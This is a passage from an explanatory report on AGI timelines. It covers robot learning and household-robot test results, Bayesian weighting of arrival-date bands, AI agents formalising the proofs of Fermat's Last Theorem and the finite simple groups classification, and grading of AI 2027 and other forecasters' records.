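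The hardware is a further problem. Holson says touch sensors are expensive, delicate and far behind cameras. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, puts the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000 and the battery life of the best four-legged robots at two hours. Motors and joints wear out, so practice also adds repair costs. Even a perfect robot would spread more slowly than software because, as *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out, somebody has to build each one.

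Robots that mainly move around are well ahead of robots that handle objects. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Self-driving taxis, delivery robots and underwater inspection craft are therefore already in commercial use, while most household robots are still in trials.

### How robots learn

Most leading developers now use some form of pretrained model, and the most common is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Training and using one takes four steps:

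1. Start with a model pretrained on images and text, which already has a concept of a teapot and knows that people fill it with water.
2. Record a person operating the robot remotely, including the camera images, the instruction and every movement.
3. Train the model to predict the operator's next movements from the images and the instruction.
4. In use, have the model look, predict a short movement, carry it out and look again.

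The first step reduces the robot data needed, because the recordings only have to teach movement. The last step lets the robot correct small errors. In one of Figure's videos, a robot missed a toy, changed its angle and tried again. Unlike large chat models, VLAs are also small and fast enough to control an arm directly.

The main weakness of these robots is that they imitate their operators, so they have no example to follow in a situation the operator never encountered. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, today's most advanced systems can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail on anything outside their training data.

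In simulation, a robot can fall any number of times without breaking, and thousands of copies can practise at once. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training the lowest layer of a robot's control system in more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. Even at normal speed, one day of this would equal over 500 years of practice. The developers randomly vary the simulated physics so that the real world is just one more variation. Simulated training works better for walking than for handling objects, because contact between fingers and a crumpled towel is hard to simulate accurately.

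Video-generating models could provide another kind of simulated world. The robot company 1X derives its robot's actions from such a model, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says some of these models are beginning to learn how the physical world works.

Researchers disagree about whether more data will be enough. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls that premise fundamentally flawed, and Yann LeCun argues that what worked for language doesn't work for robots. Figure is betting heavily that more data will be enough. Its dataset, Index, consists of recordings of people doing physical tasks and reportedly grows by roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, Figure gathers as many hours in two days as the phone maker Xiaomi used for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), though recordings of people are probably less useful per hour than recordings of robots.

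### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published the most informative test so far of whether this works. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere, but Figure had collected no data in the homes and used toys, towels and bedding that weren't in the data for those chores.

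腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes to test its robots on housework") reports that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and that any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. In a blind evaluation, Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56% (爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), "Figure sends robots into strangers' homes unprepared for the first time").

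An otherwise identical model without the Index training scored only 9%. That is strong evidence that robots can learn something useful from recordings of people. But the weaker model started from random weights, while most developers start from a model already trained on images and text, so the comparison doesn't show that Index is better than the usual method. Figure also designed and ran the test, which covered only three chores, a small part of housework.

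The robots were slow at some chores. Tidying took about a minute and a half in one demonstration, but folding four towels took more than five minutes (智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), "Figure's new model does chores in 30 unfamiliar homes").

### Results elsewhere

Robots do much better when the task and the place stay the same. The table includes the best-documented results from Rivière and Denain's review. Developers reported most of these results.

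| Robot and task | Conditions | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1 folding napkins | One task for 24 hours, no human help | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |
| Figure's humanoid sorting packages | One-hour uncut video | About 95% | About a quarter of human speed |
| Physical Intelligence folding T-shirts and shorts | Laundry tests | 95%, but 75% on harder items such as jeans | About a fifth of human speed on simple items, a tenth or less on jeans |
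| Physical Intelligence on Holson's challenges | Training on each task | About 52% on average | About a fifth of human speed for using a key |

Commercial use is good evidence too, because customers stop paying for robots that don't work. DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that a Figure robot at BMW's plant in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. That is about one part every 50 seconds, but the robot worked behind extra safety barriers and had one narrow job.

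Laboratory results depend heavily on what changes between training and testing. *WLA³* (2026) reports that a real robot had an 81.9% success rate on six tasks from its training after researchers moved the objects or changed the lighting and background. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), which uses a simulated kitchen, four models completed between 0.7% and 4.4% of multi-step household tasks they had not trained on. Xiaomi's model later averaged 57.4% on the same benchmark, but that average includes tasks from the training data, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores.

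Benchmarks also differ greatly in difficulty. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) lists four models that score 94% to 98% on one simulated test, LIBERO, but 36% to 50% on another, RoboCasa. The choice of test can therefore support either the claim that robots are nearly ready or a more sceptical view. A sceptic could also cite the AI Index figure in Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026), which implies 12% success at household tasks.

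Independent testing is still rare because it requires either hardware or large simulations. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot models, but some teams often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* treats this as a way of gaming the results. Demonstration videos are worse evidence because, as Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, a video may show the one success in 100 attempts.

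### Counting human help

1X plans to sell its NEO home robot for $20,000 with only basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder chores. A success rate that includes such help is weak evidence of what the robot can do alone.

Slow robots make this help more expensive than it looks. Suppose a robot takes ten times as long as a person and a remote operator controls it for 10% of that time. The operator then works as long as the person would have, and the robot has saved no labour at all. In general:

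human time used / human time replaced = (robot's time / person's time) × share of time with human help

A robot that takes five times as long and needs human help for the same share of that time saves half the labour. Slowness matters much less when the robot needs no help, since it can fold laundry while its owner is out.

### Forecasts for robots

Company leaders make the boldest predictions. Jensen Huang claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability within the year. None of the results above support this claim. Elon Musk has said that Tesla could be selling its Optimus robot to the public by the end of 2027, for as little as $20,000.

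Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030. The price seems the easier part, since some humanoids already cost less than that. A robot could learn new tasks from video and still fail at them too often to be useful.

Holson has shortened his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. In September 2025 he published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months. Holson still expects a long wait between a working demonstration and a product. Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

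AGI that can't do physical work might shorten the wait for robots that can. In Berman and colleagues' tests, models given a graphics chip and four hours could already train simple walking controllers, and better models should design better ones. They could do less to speed up collecting data from real objects and building factories.

### A threshold for physical work

Physical Intelligence's robots passed most of Holson's challenges, but Holson says they might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. A threshold for general physical skill therefore has to specify a test somewhere the robot has never been.

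Rivière and Denain's review lists eleven household and workshop tasks and rates how far robots had got with each by February 2026.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | In commercial use | Over 99%, in warehouses that suit the robot |
| Sorting packages | Works in the lab | About 95% in one setting |
| Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Helix 2.5's 56% in 30 new homes, for towels, toys and beds |
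| Cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash; watering plants | Severe limits in the lab | Parts of each job, or poor-quality attempts |
| Inserting small objects; connecting cables inside a PC | Severe limits in the lab | Single skills, mostly with familiar objects |
| Cooking simple meals; assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Fragments of the task |

A reader could count a task as passed when a robot completes it in 90% of trials across at least 30 unfamiliar homes or workshops, takes no more than four times as long as a person, and needs at most 5% of the human time it replaces. Rivière and Denain think a success rate of roughly 90% would open a large consumer market for laundry and cleaning robots. The other numbers are illustrative.

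On the results above, robots haven't passed any of the eleven tasks. Warehouse robots have shown enough reliability only in familiar places, and Helix 2.5, which has operated in unfamiliar ones, isn't reliable enough. If one type of robot passes six of the tasks by the end of 2029, including cooking or furniture assembly, requiring physical work will probably add only a few years to a forecast of AGI in the 2030s. If robots have passed only laundry and tidying by then, anyone whose definition of AGI includes physical work should allow for a much longer delay. Neither result would change the forecast date for AGI that does only cognitive work.

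## Weighing the pathways and revising the weights

After checking the preconditions, a reader still has to decide how likely each pathway is. The probabilities of the four date bands have to add up to 100%, and the easiest way to set them is to start from dates. For illustration, a reader might give AGI a 30% chance of existing by the end of 2029, 70% by the end of 2039 and 90% by the end of 2049. The accelerated band then gets 30%, the central band 40% (70 minus 30), the extended band 20% (90 minus 70) and the conservative band the remaining 10%.

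The weights apply to arrival dates, regardless of how AGI is reached. If AGI arrives in 2033 because somebody found the idea Yann LeCun says is missing, it still counts towards the central band. A reader who cares about the explanation can split a band, for example by dividing the 40% into 30% for present trends and 10% for a new idea.

The bands differ in length, so the weights are easier to compare as yearly chances. The accelerated band has only about three years left, so 30% amounts to roughly 11% a year. The weights imply about 8% a year in the 2030s and 10% a year in the 2040s, provided AGI hasn't already arrived. Someone with these weights therefore expects the yearly chance to dip in the 2030s. That could make sense if growth in computing power slows after 2029. A reader who has no reason to expect a dip should probably change the weights.

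The simplest way to get the separate probability of a jump in capability is to estimate its chance within each band, multiply each chance by the band's weight and add the results. In this invented example, a possible research loop raises the chance in the accelerated band, and a possible new method raises it in the conservative band.

| Band | Weight | Chance of a jump in this band | Weight × chance |
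|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Central | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Extended | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Conservative | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.5% |

The 11.5% overlaps with the four weights, so adding it to them would count the same futures twice.

### When the options are badly drawn

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel chose between three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also review research at the level of a capable PhD student and book a week-long family holiday, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by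 itself. The "moderate" scenario falls between the two.

Critics fairly objected that the panel had no option for less progress than "slow". Someone who expected AI to stall in 2026 had to choose "slow", and the label may have made a good deal of progress look like the minimum. One of the survey's authors replied that the question asked which scenario matched *best*, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists even thought that the slow scenario had already happened. One critic called the scenario nearly AGI or AGI outright, but that goes too far, since its AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways and fails at half of the day-long software jobs.

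Each scenario also combines abilities that may not arrive at the same time. By December 2026, AI had gone far beyond the slow scenario in mathematics, while most household robots were still in trials. Anyone choosing the best match has to decide how much weight to give household robotics relative to mathematics.

The institute then misreported the answers. Its report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most resemble the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked what *percentage of the panel* would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which is a forecast of a vote. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 20% would choose it even if it didn't. The expected vote is

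0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would be implying only about a 4% chance of rapid progress.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the world most resembles the rapid scenario. Some respondents probably misread the question too, and the correction can't fix their answers. At least one superforecaster said he had answered as if the question asked for a probability.

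The institute had good reason to ask about a vote, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. It would have been better to ask each expert for a personal probability as well.

### Updating on a report

When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

new weight = old weight × likelihood / sum of (old weight × likelihood) over all the bands

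The likelihood is the chance of seeing the evidence if AGI arrives in that band. Suppose a report finds that AI has sharply sped up AI research. A reader might think such a report had a 60% chance of appearing by now if AGI arrives before 2030, but only a 5% chance if it arrives after 2049 or never. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Band | Old weight | Likelihood | Old weight × likelihood | New weight |
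|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 55% |
| Central | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 37% |
| Extended | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 6% |
| Conservative | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.325 | 100% |

The likelihoods don't have to add up to 1, because each is calculated assuming a different pathway. Only their ratios matter, so halving all four would leave the new weights unchanged.

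Now suppose the reader trusts the report less. There is a 50% chance that it is sound. Otherwise it is publicity, which would have had a 40% chance of appearing whenever AGI is due. The likelihood for the accelerated band becomes

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

The same calculation gives 0.35, 0.25 and 0.225 for the other likelihoods. The new weights are about 41%, 39%, 14% and 6%. The accelerated band gains 11 points instead of 25, and the conservative band keeps more than half of its weight, because publicity could easily appear even if AGI is far off.

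Readers can easily count the same evidence twice. A second report with the original likelihoods would raise the probability of the accelerated band from 55% to 74% if it were independent of the first. But the AI Futures Project's November forecast moved largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, so a reader who has already updated on the assessment should update very little on the forecast.

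The absence of a report is evidence too. If no such report had appeared by the chosen date, the likelihoods would be 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, and the accelerated band would fall to about 18%. Working out both results beforehand is a useful check, because the average of the possible new weights, weighted by how likely each result is, has to equal the old weight:

0.325 × 55.4% + 0.675 × 17.8% ≈ 30%

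A reader who would raise the accelerated band whatever happened has made a mistake.

The chance of a jump needs to be updated separately from the weights. The new weights from the trusted report only lower the total in the earlier table from 11.5% to about 11%, because the accelerated band's gain offsets the losses elsewhere. But a report of faster AI research may also make a runaway loop more likely. If that raised the chance of a jump in the accelerated band from 15% to 25%, the total would be about 17%.

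### Two triggers for a rethink

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI shows it can "autonomously complete multiweek software engineering projects" or has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

They also warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. This is sensible advice for a government, but a forecaster can commit to more in advance, since revising a probability takes almost no effort and is easy to reverse.

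### Two very large proofs

The best candidates for the software trigger are two mathematical projects from 2026. Both formalised a proof that people had already found, rewriting it in Lean so that a computer could check every step.

In August, a small team at Anthropic had Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents finished the formalization in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

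According to the log in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote and proved the intermediate statements, and checked the statements other agents had written. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise.

The second project was the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says the company's engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 contributors, eight credited for mathematics, and include the blueprint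 the agents received at the start.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| People's part | Stated the theorem, provided the platform and sometimes set priorities | Wrote a blueprint and directed the agents |

### What counts as autonomous

In the 11-day Fermat run, the agents came close to working without a person checking or correcting the steps. Peng's instructions, much like a manager's, were about which theorem to prove next, and Lean checked the steps.

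The agents did the mathematics, but the project as a whole was less autonomous. In several earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that maps which theorems depend on which.

The group-theory project is the larger achievement but weaker evidence of autonomy. If all 31 contributors worked full-time for the 24 days, they put in about two person-years. Some may have done far less, but "directed" suggests more than occasional comments on priorities. The agents, or the people directing them, also had to find another route after a problem in a published argument came to light during the project.

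### Calendar days or human days

If "multiweek" is measured in calendar time, the less autonomous project would pass the trigger at 24 days, while the more autonomous one would fail at 11. Slower runs would also be more likely to pass. If Anthropic had used half as many agents, the Fermat run might have taken three weeks and passed.

Human-equivalent time, meaning how long skilled people would need, is a better measure. METR uses it for time horizons, and it doesn't depend on how fast the AI runs. Both projects pass easily by this standard. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* ("AI writes nearly a million lines of code to check a huge mathematical proof"), reports that formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification,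 took 15 people six years. A Chinese team's AI system formalised that theorem and three more in about seven months.

These comparisons are rough. A grant's length doesn't measure how long the work takes, and the 15 people may not have worked full-time. Claude also had a head start from earlier human work, including 106 files adapted from existing projects. But even if the five-year estimate were a hundred times too high, the job would still have taken humans more than two weeks.

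The agents' own estimates were no better a guide to difficulty. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan listed "1–3 weeks" for the remaining work on one major theorem, and they finished it that evening.

Later theorems in these proofs also depend on earlier ones, so the proofs are more than collections of separate small problems. In the Chinese project, the longest chain of dependencies had 458 layers, and the longest single run lasted just over nine days.

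A more serious doubt is whether formalising a proof is software engineering. The goal is one sentence that never changes, a computer catches every logical error, and there are no customer complaints to handle. Most software projects have none of these advantages. Even with them, Anthropic says the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, would accept. On METR's broader set of tasks, recent models succeed about half the time on work that takes a person a week, which is short of "multiweek".

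The software trigger has therefore been met for projects that a computer can check completely, but not for software engineering in general. A clearer version would require AI to succeed in at least half of its attempts at projects that take a skilled person four weeks. People could set the goal but not step in to fix the work, and the project's maintainers would have to accept the result. Both numbers are illustrative.

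### Half of AI research

The trigger about AI research is harder to apply because it leaves open how to measure "half". Anthropic has almost certainly passed it if the measure is lines of code. If its staff merge eight times as much code as before and write no more by hand than they did then, AI accounts for at least seven-eighths of the total. But AI still seems far from making half of the company's decisions about what to investigate.

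Working time is probably the fairest measure of how much research AI has automated. Suppose AI does half of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Coding then goes twice as fast, which matches Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift in the August update by Lifland and colleagues. But if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, AI has automated only a quarter of the research.

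METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, but this doesn't settle the matter because it measures the pace of progress, not the share of work that is automated. Either can rise without the other. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more automation just to maintain their current rate of progress, in which case the share could pass 50% with no acceleration.

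Measured by working time, AI has probably not automated half of AI research as of December 2026, though the evidence is thin. AI companies hold the best data, such as internal records of whether a person or an AI did each piece of work. Anyone using this trigger should specify the company, measure and data source before the next results come out.

### How forecasters have done

How far to trust a forecast depends partly on the forecaster's record. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, because it would happen only once and hasn't happened yet. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2015 analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

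Forecasts over shorter periods can be scored, and in October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most expected 3 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
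| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters expected $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most expected none | None so far |

Todd's own formal forecasts did fairly well. Three were within his stated ranges or on course to be, and the two that missed were both much too slow. However, his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

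The scoring is limited because Todd chose the comparisons and graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. It also relies on benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to score, and benchmarks mostly test work with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest. The results are a good reason to distrust late forecasts for that kind of work, but a weaker reason to change a forecast of AGI, which must also do work that nobody can check automatically. They don't show whether to trust AI researchers, who know the subject, or superforecasters, who know how to forecast, because there is no evidence yet about which kind of knowledge matters more for AGI.

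Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. Multiplying Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives two to nine years, or roughly the end of 2028 to the end of 2035. That range covers much of the accelerated and central bands. However, the rule comes from 18 months of product and benchmark forecasts, so applying it to AGI is a big extrapolation.

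### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it makes many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares each number with what happened and calculates how fast events moved relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule.

In February 2026 they put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the story's. Results for individual predictions varied widely. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the story's $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

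The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures. One input was also ambiguous, because time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in their original model but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

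By July, new data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The table converts these figures into dates, counting from April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out. In the story, the superhuman coder Agent-3 is at work by March 2027, and the superhuman researcher Agent-4 arrives that September.

| Pace since April 2025 | Agent-3's equivalent | Agent-4's equivalent |
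|---|---|---|
| 65% | March 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 75% | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 90% | May 2027 | December 2027 |

Even the slowest pace puts both systems well inside the accelerated band. But the table assumes a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they moved their projected takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

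The grading also covers the easier part of the story, since in 2025 AI was still mostly a tool for human researchers, both in the story and in reality. A good score for that year supports the story's account of existing trends, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will go on to run the research by itself, as the later dates require.

### Medians that moved both ways

The same forecasters' medians first moved to later dates. Sarma and colleagues describe Kokotajlo as shifting his median from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, which may exaggerate the change because his median was already later than 2027 when *AI 2027* came out. The medians have since moved earlier, and the table gives them for the Automated Coder.

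| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Kokotajlo lowered the bar |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |

The later dates fit the evidence that *AI 2027* had named in advance, since progress in 2025 was slower than in its scenario. But the forecasters published their grading in February 2026, after Kokotajlo had revised his forecast, so it supports the revision but did not cause it.

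Most of the April revision came from new results showing faster growth in METR's time horizons, an indicator the group's model already relied on. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Part of the change came from METR's switch to a new version of its test.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He did not base this change on evidence named in advance. At a steady doubling time of four months, the change accounts for about six of the roughly 18 months by which his median moved. It could still be right, since the old requirement may have been too high if a model is more useful than its time horizon suggests. But a forecaster who lowers a requirement after seeing a good result should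 also publish the date that the old requirement would have given.

The August revision was smaller and came mainly from new methods. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found reassuring. But they chose the new methods after seeing much of the data, so the agreement is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. When they revised their forecast again in November because of METR's assessment, uplift was already their preferred indicator. They had therefore named this kind of evidence in advance, but they hadn't said how much a given result would change their forecast.

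A good forecaster's next revision shouldn't be predictable, so changing direction isn't a fault. Three moves in a row towards earlier dates are only weak evidence that the group keeps underreacting to new information, because three moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

The uplift method lets forecasters specify in advance what evidence would change their forecast. Kokotajlo's August inputs were a coding uplift of 2x, with the part that AI adds doubling every five months. They imply an uplift of about 6x by August 2027. If a comparable estimate gives only 3x by then, the part that AI adds will have taken a year to double. At that rate, the Automated Coder would arrive around November 2030, three years later than his August median.
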